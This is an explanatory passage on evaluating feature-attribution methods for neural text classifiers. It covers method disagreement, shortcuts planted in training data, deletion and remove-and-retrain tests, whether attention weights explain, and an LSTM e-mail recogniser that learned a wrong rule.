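Researchers can check an explanation of a hand-built network against its weights, which show what it computes, but users of a trained network have no such reference. Many of them run several attribution methods on the same decision and hope the results match. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods.

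### How much the methods disagree

All but one of the interviewees thought scores from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these answers. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common,

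$$\frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k},$$

where $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of top features. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. The last two measures compare the order of any features the user chooses, using a rank correlation and the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

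For text, they trained an LSTM that sorted news items into four topics with 90.7% accuracy. They explained its decisions on 7,600 test items with LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. They then compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest, a quarter of the average item.

Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but the measure is very strict. If one method puts an extra word first and otherwise keeps the other method's order, every other word moves down a place and rank agreement is 0, even though the two lists share 10 of their 11 words. Feature agreement is easier to interpret. Krishna and colleagues report that plain gradients and gradient times input, one of the better-matched pairs, shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% for two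 random lists.

They also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations of a network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input only 7%. The most common reason, given in 33% of cases, was that the method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it. In 32% of cases, participants said that the explanation fitted their intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

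### Agreement as a test

Some researchers have treated agreement with an established method as evidence that a new method is faithful. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) examined this practice with a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They explained the models' predictions on 500 texts from each of five datasets and compared the methods' word rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

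Leaving out attention weights and pairs of closely related methods, the average correlation between methods was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. If there are no ties, two methods on average put 71% of word pairs in the same order for the LSTM and 55% for DistilBERT, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement between the same two methods also varied with the type of network. On sentences from the Stanford treebank, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline back through the network) had a correlation of 0.87 for the LSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

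Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods should not be used to test faithfulness. Several rankings can be equally faithful, since each describes only a small part of what a model does, and a correlation measures only how similar two rankings are. The study's measure of agreement also gives equal weight to every pair of words, including pairs of unimportant words whose order may mean little. High agreement does not prove faithfulness either, because methods can share an assumption. Here, for example, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both used the padding token as their baseline.

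Agreement between methods may still help flag uncertain decisions. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods on a transformer that sorted medical abstracts by diagnosis. The methods' top words overlapped strongly in clearly defined categories and much less where the diagnosis was uncertain. This could be because a few words dominate the easy cases, so almost any method ranks them first.

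*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) evaluated explanation methods with five tests instead of measuring their agreement with each other. One was a deletion test, and another compared the methods' scores with human annotations. A third checked whether the scores reflected the model's confidence. The last two checked whether similar internal activations led to similar explanations, one across retrained models and the other across texts. The study covered a convolutional network, an LSTM and the transformer BERT.

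A gradient method had the best or second-best average in every combination of network and task. For the LSTM, LIME averaged 0.23 on long film reviews, below the 0.34 for random scores, but it did well on pairs of short sentences, averaging 0.76. These averages don't rank the methods by faithfulness, because they include agreement with human annotators. On the test across retrained models, occlusion was the best method for the LSTM on all three tasks. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that simple occlusion may therefore explain recurrent networks best, but one test is weak evidence for this when gradient methods did better overall.

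### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain much of the disagreement by treating attribution methods as surrogates. They show that eight common methods all solve a problem of the form

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, \mathbf{x}, \xi).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $G$ is the family of weighted sums, and $\xi$ is a random change to the input $\mathbf{x}$, drawn from a distribution $Z$ called the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how poorly the surrogate $g$ approximates the network on a changed input.

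LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion remove elements and compare outputs, with different weights for different removals. Plain gradients add very small noise and compare slopes. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 and also compares slopes. It averages gradients because the average slope is the constant slope with the smallest average squared error. Gradient times input does the same with factors very close to 1.

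The film-review scorer shows how this produces disagreement. It adds 2 points per word of praise and caps the total at 3. For "gripping, beautiful", plain gradients give each word 0, occlusion gives 1, and integrated gradients gives 1.5. The table shows how well these scores predict the points lost when the review changes.

| Change to the review | Actual loss | Scores of 0 | Scores of 1 | Scores of 1.5 |
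|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken "gripping" by 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Remove "gripping" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Remove both words | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Each set of scores is exactly right for one kind of change and wrong for the other two. Averaging the scores across methods would give each word 0.83, which is wrong for all three kinds of change.

Han and colleagues generalise this in their "no free lunch theorem". Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any weighted sum can have over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least $d$. This is because the explanation is itself a weighted sum, so its error is at least $d$ at some input, and some neighbourhood contains that input. The theorem doesn't establish whether that neighbourhood matters in practice. If the network is itself a weighted sum, $d$ is zero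 and the conflict can disappear.

The same reasoning applies to tests of explanations. Han and colleagues ranked the inputs of a network that predicts life expectancy, then changed the lowest-ranked ones, which should have little effect on the output. When they set these inputs to zero, the removal methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. A deletion test therefore favours occlusion and other methods that approximate the effect of deletion.

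This account does not cover DeepLIFT. Methods can also disagree because of too few samples or a software bug.

### Choosing a method

A user should therefore start by choosing the change to the input that matters for the task, such as removing a word. Han and colleagues also rule out any method that can't recover the network when the network is itself a simple model of the same kind as the surrogate. For inputs that are either present or absent, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion pass this test. For continuous inputs, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a version of LIME that adds noise to the input) pass, while the other five fail because they return each weight multiplied by the input's value. None of the eight passes for inputs that can take several separate values. Text doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because a word can be removed or replaced by any of thousands of others. Removal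 methods suit questions about absence, but they don't show what effect a different word would have had.

The choice of neighbourhood also limits what a user can conclude. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that a user can learn nothing definite about a complex model's decision function from a single explanation without also knowing that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. A user can check how well the surrogate fits the network by comparing their outputs on new variations of the text. Han and colleagues know of no LIME software that holds back samples for this check.

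Another response is to train the network so that different explanation methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This may reduce confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful when the network was trained to produce it.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted a shortcut in the training data to test how well explanation methods work on an LSTM trained on real text. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but is not expected to hold elsewhere. For example, they cite work showing that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

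They planted three types of shortcut, all using made-up words:

- **Single token:** the word #0 or #1 determines the label.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label, but only if another made-up word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the label is 0 if #0 comes before #1, and 1 if #1 comes before #0.

The researchers used short sentences from SST2 (a two-class version of the Stanford treebank), IMDB film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They made each dataset 20% larger by copying random texts, inserting the made-up words at random positions and setting the label by the rule. For the two-word shortcuts, they also added one of the words to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a single word would not be a reliable clue.

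Two checks showed that the networks used the shortcuts. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, every LSTM was at least 99.8% accurate and every BERT model at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data were only 50% accurate on the same texts, so the ordinary words could not have given the answer. Accuracy on unmodified texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

These checks are convincing for the single word but incomplete for the two-word shortcuts. Every text in the shortcut test contained both words, so a network that ignored the context word would also have scored 100%. Such a network is unlikely, because it would have made mistakes on the training texts that had only one of the words added. But testing the trained networks on texts with only one of the words would have shown whether they used both.

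### One word and two

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of top-ranked words that were planted. They checked the top word for the single-token shortcut and the top two words for the others. The table shows the results for a bidirectional LSTM on SST2.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
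| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| LIME, unknown-word replacement, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The L2 norm is the length of the gradient vector, so it ranks words in the same order as the squared length used for film reviews. The integrated-gradients results are for the predicted probability. For the class score, they were 1.00, 0.87 and 0.71.

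All four methods almost always found a single planted word, but all did worse when the shortcut needed two. The gradient norm usually found one of the two words and missed the other. For the ordered pair, in sentences of about 20 words, a reader would have had to go an average of 15 words down the gradient norm's ranking to find both.

A ranking can still reveal a shortcut that needs two words. If a model requires both words, LIME's scores converge to about half the effect for each, which would put both at the top. The gradient may have failed because one of the words drives a gate into saturation, but this is a guess, since Bastings and colleagues did not examine the gates.

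Longer texts made the problem worse for gradient times input. On the IMDB reviews, it still found every planted word when the shortcut was a single word, but its precision for the token in context fell to 0.35. A reader would have to go 212 words down the ranking to find both words of that shortcut, compared with 161 for random scores. Doing worse than random suggests that the method often scored one of the two words as evidence against the decision.

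One objection is that the ordinary words in a text might support the same label as the shortcut and deserve high scores too. The researchers repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

On SST2, gradient times input beat the gradient norm for the LSTM but did worse for BERT, scoring 0.29, 0.58 and 0.31 against the gradient norm's 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A method's success on one architecture is therefore poor evidence that it will work on the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

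### Small settings, large effects

The user of a gradient method has to combine the derivatives for a word's vector into a single score. For the single token on SST2, taking the L2 norm gave a precision of 0.95, while averaging the derivatives gave 0.28 because positive and negative values cancel out. The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values, scored 0.96, and averaging the absolute values would rank the words in the same order. On the toxic comments, however, averaging the derivatives did better than the L2 norm, by 0.59 to 0.37.

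Atanasova and colleagues also preferred the norm, but their results for gradient times input conflict with those of Bastings and colleagues. On sentence pairs, taking the L2 norm of the products gave the LSTM an average of 0.82 over the five tests, compared with 0.43 for taking their mean. The mean ranks words in the same order as the sum, which found the planted words so well in the study by Bastings and colleagues. The two studies tested different things, so a recommendation from one may be wrong for the other's purpose.

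The best baseline for integrated gradients depended on the dataset. With the LSTM's class score and the token in context, the unknown-word baseline scored higher than the zero vector on SST2 (0.87 against 0.72), but lower on the toxic comments (0.71 against 0.95). For LIME, replacing words with the unknown-word token scored higher than deleting them on SST2 (0.84 against 0.72), but lower on the toxic comments (0.85 against 0.96).

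Increasing the number of points for integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference for the LSTM. For LIME on long reviews with the token in context, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 raised precision from 0.50 to 0.66, but using 3,000 didn't raise it further.

These results come from one trained network per setting, so differences of a few hundredths may not hold up if someone repeats the training. The reversals are larger and therefore harder to dismiss. A paper that reports only "integrated gradients" leaves out a choice that could change the conclusion, so Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting such choices.

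Developers may find the planting procedure more useful than the rankings it produced. A developer who suspects a certain type of shortcut can plant one in their own data, retrain the network and see which settings find it. The result applies most directly to the retrained network and the planted type of shortcut, but it is still more relevant to the developer's problem than a benchmark on someone else's data.

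### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

In the planting test, the researchers knew which words to look for, and every text they examined contained them. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut has to come across a text that contains it and then recognise the highlighted word as a problem.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with image classifiers. They trained networks to rely on planted signals, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands. To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that the network had not assigned to the signal's class and measured the share that switched to that class. They required a share above 85% for the affected networks and below 10% for the normal ones.

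When the images contained a tag, the heatmaps usually marked it, but often they did so even when the network ignored it. The researchers scored how closely heatmaps from integrated gradients matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On photographs of dogs, the score was 0.79 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.77 for the normal network. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, at 0.67 against 0.46. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network, but weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

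The heatmaps of affected and normal networks still differed when the image had no tag. But heatmaps from two separately trained networks may differ anyway, and a developer usually has only one network.

The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. The affected classifier got a median rating of 4 from people who saw only its predictions and 3 from people who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps may have raised doubts, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. The SmoothGrad median was also 3 when participants were told about possible planted signals. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, knew about the possible signals and used a method that tests for a concept named in advance.

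*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, so a positive result shows that the explanations contain useful information, but not that someone with only one model would notice it.

Shortcuts may be easier to spot in text than in images, because a reader can at least see which word has a high score. LIME exposed a shortcut that nobody had planted when it highlighted "Posting" and "Host" in a newsgroup post about atheism. Those words were obviously irrelevant to the topic, as #0 and #1 would be in a film review, but a shortcut that looks like a normal part of the text is easier to miss.

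Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested a more natural case by linking actors' names to favourable or hostile film reviews. They criticise earlier studies for planting only extreme shortcuts. Their shortcut appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, compared with about a sixth of the training texts in the study by Bastings and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019. When they replaced the actor in a favourable review with one linked to hostile reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. Even a name that matched the correct class only 80% of the time had some effect.

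A heatmap that highlights an actor's name in a favourable review would look plausible, and a reader might think the network had understood praise for the actor. Swapping the name for another, as the researchers did, would show whether the network was responding to the name itself. They also traced the shortcut to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, and used those heads to build an attribution method that detected the names well. The method can't explain a plain LSTM, which has no attention heads. The researchers had also chosen the names themselves.

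## Masking important words and retraining the network

Much of the evidence about attribution methods comes from deletion tests, but there is a serious objection to them:

1. A deletion test treats a changed prediction as a sign that the network relied on the removed words.
2. A sentence with words cut out is an out-of-distribution input, because the network learned from whole sentences.
3. Training shapes a network's behaviour only on inputs like those in the training data. On other inputs, its output can be almost anything.
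4. The prediction may therefore change because the shortened sentence is strange, and not because it has lost evidence.

How much this matters depends on how unusual the shortened text is and how badly the network handles unusual text. Removing one adjective from a long review leaves an ordinary review. Most tests also compare a method with random removal, which produces odd sentences too. This comparison helps but isn't conclusive, because removing a verb usually disrupts a sentence more than removing "the". A method that favoured verbs could therefore beat random removal without finding any evidence for the class.

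### Removing the words or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two measures of this kind. Let $m(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability that a model gives its predicted class, and $r$ the words that an explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(\mathbf{x}) - m(\mathbf{x} \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(\mathbf{x}) - m(r).$$

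Suppose a model gives a review a 0.95 probability of being favourable. Removing the words selected by the explanation lowers the probability to 0.60, while keeping only those words lowers it to 0.90. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.35, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

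The objection applies to both measures, but more strongly to sufficiency when the selection is small. The film reviews in the benchmark average 774 tokens, so removing the top 1% leaves a review nearly intact, while keeping only the top 1% leaves about eight disconnected words.

On these reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested an LSTM that took its word vectors from BERT. LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. LIME did clearly better, but it fits its scores to the network's outputs on shortened texts, so it would do well on these measures even if those outputs changed mostly because the shortened texts were unusual input.

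On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's sufficiency for another LSTM was −0.154, so the LSTM was more confident when given only the words LIME selected than when given the full text. The other words may have interfered with its prediction, or it may have been overconfident about fragments. Sufficiency can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Retraining after each round of masking

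In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy for images called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). It masks the highest-scoring inputs throughout the training and test data, trains a new network on the masked data and measures its accuracy. The masked test data therefore resembles the data the new network was trained on. If this network is less accurate than one retrained with random masking, the masked inputs must have held information that the rest could not replace.

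ROAR has trouble with redundant evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", either "great" or "liked" is enough to show that the review is positive. If a network uses only "great", a faithful method may rank "liked" near the bottom. After ROAR masks "great", the new network can use "liked", so its accuracy stays high. Accuracy would also stay high if the method had chosen the wrong word, so ROAR can't distinguish the two cases.

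Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, solved this by recomputing the scores with each new network. Their procedure, Recursive ROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the full texts.
2. Score every word in the training and test texts for the text's correct class.
3. Mask another tenth of each text, choosing the highest-scoring words and leaving earlier masks in place.
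4. Train a new network on the masked training texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new network, until every word is masked.

Once "great" is masked, the retrained network has to use "liked", so a faithful method should rank "liked" highly and the next round will mask it. Madsen and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same signal. They used the weights of a linear model as the scores. The recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, and the original ROAR did worse.

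They summarise each method in one number. Let $p(r)$ be the performance after masking a share $r$ of the words by score, and $b(r)$ the performance after masking the same share at random. The score is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}.$$

A method scores 0% if it does no better than random masking, and would score 100% if its first masks reduced performance to the level of a fully masked text. In practice, the integrals are sums over steps of 10%.

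The experiment used RoBERTa, a transformer, and a bidirectional LSTM with attention on eight datasets. The Stanford treebank contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains full reviews. Two datasets contain hospital notes of more than 2,000 words, from which the network has to detect diabetes or tell chronic from acute anaemia. In another, the network has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The last three contain artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three facts from the story. The table shows the LSTM's results, averaged over five random starts.

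| Dataset | Attention | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentences | 15.7% | 7.6% | 28.0% | 37.8% |
| Film reviews, full | 29.8% | 3.1% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| Diabetes notes | 66.5% | 57.4% | 33.7% | 11.4% |
| Anaemia notes | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 36.5% | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |
| Stories, one fact | 66.5% | 66.1% | 71.2% | 59.1% |
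| Stories, two facts | 75.4% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 34.6% |
| Stories, three facts | 77.7% | 73.0% | 53.9% | 25.9% |

Integrated gradients came first on both sets of film reviews and last on the diabetes notes, the sentence pairs and all three sets of stories. It also took about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient. For RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored 56.7% on the sentence pairs, where it had done worse than random masking for the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method in general, and that users have to measure faithfulness for their own task and type of network.

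The results on single sentences from film reviews suggest that the out-of-distribution problem is mild for short texts. With retraining, gradient times input beat the gradient norm by 28.0% to 7.6%. It also won the 2019 deletion test, which did not use retraining, by 66 to 35. The ranking was the same in both tests, although the networks and the details of the methods differed.

A negative score means that masking by the method's ranking left more usable information than masking at random. One cause could be that the masks leak the correct class. If a method marks "bad" as evidence for hostile reviews, the test masks "bad" there but may leave it in favourable ones, as in "not bad at all". The retrained network can then learn that "bad" indicates a favourable review. Recomputing the importance scores reduces the problem, because the next round may mask "bad" in the favourable reviews too.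 Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but cannot make it look more faithful.

### Are attention weights explanations?

Attention scored highest on five of the eight datasets. This is surprising, because the best-known paper on the subject had concluded that attention weights do not explain an LSTM's decisions.

An LSTM with attention does not classify a text from its final hidden state alone. It computes a weight $\alpha_t$ for each position and classifies from the weighted average

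$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t ,$$

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. The network computes these weights anyway, so a heatmap of them costs nothing. But $h_t$ is the hidden state at word $t$, and in a bidirectional LSTM it may contain information from the entire text. A high weight on a position therefore doesn't mean that the word at that position mattered.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two properties they expected faithful attention weights to have, one of which was agreement with other measures of importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient scores was about 0.37. It rose to 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processed each word separately, which supports the idea that agreement was low because the LSTM's hidden states mix information from different words. However, low agreement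 is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, and Jain and Wallace themselves warn against treating gradients as the truth.

Jain and Wallace also expected that different attention weights would lead to a different prediction. For a hostile film review, the LSTM put most of its attention on "waste". They kept the hidden states fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. They found a set that put the attention on "was" and gave nearly the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found very different weights that gave nearly the same output for many texts in all their datasets, although changing the weights tended to change the output when the network had detected diabetes.

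Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no network had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set them by hand, separately for each text, whereas an LSTM computes its weights with a component trained along with the rest of the network. This is the out-of-distribution objection applied to the inside of the network. A typical IMDB review also has 179 weights and only one output, so many combinations of weights unsurprisingly give the same result.

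Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to match the original network's predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded on all four datasets they tried, with no loss of accuracy, but the attention differed less than in the hand-set examples. To check whether the weights were meaningful, they used them in a simple classifier that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this classifier scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the LSTM's weights. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a network trained to differ.

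Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply shows that the original experiment did not prove attention unfaithful, but it doesn't show that attention is faithful either. The LSTM's weights clearly identify useful words, but the LSTM may have relied on different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their networks with different attention should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true explanation.

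Retraining provides more direct evidence because it masks words and lets the network compute its own attention. It shows that attention can identify the words that LSTMs of this kind need, at least on long medical notes and simple stories. On single sentences from film reviews, attention scored less than half as high as integrated gradients.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful word scores should prefer attention to methods designed to produce them. Attention requires little computation, and the retraining results also support using it for some tasks. These reasons may not extend to transformers. In the recommendation benchmark by Pandey and colleagues, scores traced from attention in a plain transformer had a correlation of +0.93 with the predicted probability after masking, whereas a faithful method should have a correlation close to −1.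 Masking the events with the highest attention scores lowered the probability least. Weighting the attention by gradients largely fixed this problem on sequences of 100 events but not on sequences of 1,000.

### A retrained network is a different network

Retraining makes the masked inputs familiar to the network, but it also replaces the network being explained. Someone who wants to know why a particular LSTM rejected a loan application gets results about other LSTMs, trained on different data. Madsen and colleagues accept this and say their test evaluates a type of network rather than a particular one. *GANMEX* (2020) goes further and describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

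Suppose words were ranked only by how strongly they are associated with each class in the training data, without using the network. Masking by this ranking could remove the useful words efficiently, so the ranking could get an excellent score. But it would give the same explanation for an LSTM that used "great" as for one that used "liked".

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that an attribution containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one that always marks the input the model relies on. The proof uses two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each the result of a fair coin toss, and the correct label is always $x_1$. The model relies on $x_1$ half the time and on $x_2$ the other half. If the attribution marks whichever input the model relies on, masking removes $x_1$ only half the time, so a retrained network can still be right 75% of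 the time. If the attribution instead always marks $x_1$, regardless of the model, masking reduces the retrained network to guessing, at 50%, which gives this attribution the better ROAR score.

Song and colleagues found a similar effect on real images. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A blurred heatmap masks connected patches, which destroys more of an image than masking scattered pixels does. On photographs of birds, masking half the pixels at random left a retrained network 71% accurate, while masking one random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate. They did not test the recursive version or text, where neighbouring words are less interchangeable than neighbouring pixels.

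A good result after retraining is therefore a reason to try a method on that type of network and task, but it does not guarantee that the method faithfully explains a network already in use.

### Networks trained to expect missing words

A better remedy is to train the network on masked texts from the start, so that the inputs in a deletion test resemble its training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already argued for testing explanations on in-distribution inputs.

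In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of the texts in each training batch whole and masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. They then ran the deletion test on the same network they were explaining, and used a statistical test of its internal values to look for signs that the masked texts were unfamiliar. Explanation methods that mask words, such as occlusion, became consistently more faithful.

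This answers both objections for networks trained this way. Someone with an existing LSTM would have to train it further, which would again make it a different network. Pandey and colleagues compute scores with the original network and measure the effect of masking with a second network, trained with 5% of events masked at random. The second network is still a substitute for the original, but it can be used to test every attribution method. Because its training masks don't depend on the scores, they can't leak the correct class.

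Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, also fine-tune a substitute network on randomly masked inputs, and they limit how much the test may remove. If training masked at most a share $\beta$ of the $N$ elements in an input, and an explanation selects $s$ elements, the test removes a random fraction

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0, \frac{\beta N}{s}\right)$$

of the selected elements, where $\alpha_0$ is the fraction the tester would otherwise choose. For example, a series with 36 time steps and 20 sensors has 720 cells. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the test removes at most 72 of them, even if the explanation selects 360 and $\alpha_0$ is a half.

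To check their test, F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to attributions. A good test should rank the noisier versions lower. For an LSTM that detected boiler faults, all the tests they compared ranked the versions almost perfectly when removing the highest-scoring cells. When the tests instead removed the lowest-scoring cells, as sufficiency does, the correlation with the correct ranking was 0.22 for a plain deletion test, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. This fits the expectation that keeping only a few elements creates stranger inputs than removing a few.

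For an LSTM on film-review sentences, the plain deletion test ranked the noisy versions as well as F-Fidelity did. But with one attribution method for images, both the plain test and ROAR ranked them almost backwards when the highest-scoring pixels were removed. The out-of-distribution problem is therefore serious in some settings and negligible in others, and a plain deletion test on short texts may be better than its critics suggest. However, users usually need to tell two good methods apart, which is harder than detecting added noise.

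### Agreement and validity

In 2026, the company Guide Labs made familiarity with the test inputs part of the definition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful with respect to a set of interventions, such as masking words, if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of each intervention within a tolerance $\xi$. For the effect on an output score, this can be written as

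$$|\Delta_{\text{observed}} - \Delta_{\text{predicted}}| \le \xi .$$

An intervention, such as masking a word, is valid if training prepared the model for it. The model Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked words, so a missing word is a normal input for it.

A plain gradient can fail on agreement when the intervention removes a word. Occlusion with a zero vector fails on validity if the LSTM never saw zero vectors in training. The definition also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's call for a graded measure, since $\xi$ can vary in size and the user has to specify which interventions matter.

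Training on masked reviews makes them valid inputs, but it doesn't solve the problem of words that depend on each other. Even if the capped scorer for "gripping, beautiful" had been trained this way, its occlusion scores would still give the correct effect of removing either word alone, but not of removing both.

### Faithful on average

A test result for a whole dataset can also hide large differences between individual explanations. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) explained a convolutional network that forecasts grocery sales for 174,685 combinations of shop and product. Kechyn chose 30 of these series at random, masked the inputs in order of their scores, and compared the change in the forecast with the change from masking in random order. An insertion test started from a blank input and restored the highest-scoring parts first.

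The attributions beat random order by an average of 0.22 in the deletion test and 0.27 in the insertion test. Both results were statistically significant (p = 0.00003 and p = 0.003), but the standard deviations across series, 0.24 and 0.44, were larger than the averages. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the attributions would do worse than random order for about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test.

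Kechyn rightly says that the results support a claim about the method across many series, not about every explanation. A larger sample of 3,000 series would make the p-values far smaller, but the share of poor explanations would stay about the same.

The same caution applies to the retraining results for LSTMs. Attention's score of 66.5% on the diabetes notes covers thousands of notes. Retraining can't produce a separate score for one patient's note, but a deletion test on a network trained with masks can. A doctor who needs to rely on one explanation could ask for that test on the patient's note, with several random deletion orders for comparison.

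## An e-mail address recogniser that had learned the wrong rule

A deletion test can check the explanation of one decision, but it gives little information about untested inputs. A general account of a network must also cover those inputs, and the network can fail badly on them even after a perfect test result.

### Perfect on 42,000 strings

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained an LSTM to recognise simple e-mail addresses. The strings used 38 characters, made up of lower-case letters, digits, @ and the full stop. A valid address consisted of letters or digits, an @, more letters or digits, and an ending such as `.com`, `.net` or `.co.uk`. The LSTM classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly.

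It also accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`. None of these has an @, and `.nem` isn't even a permitted ending.

The test missed this because its strings came from the same source as the training strings. Half were valid addresses, and Weiss and colleagues made the invalid ones by changing up to nine characters in valid addresses. A network can therefore get a perfect score with any rule that works on strings of this kind. Also, about three billion strings are possible with six characters alone, so 42,000 examples leave almost all of them untested.

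### Extracting a finite-state machine

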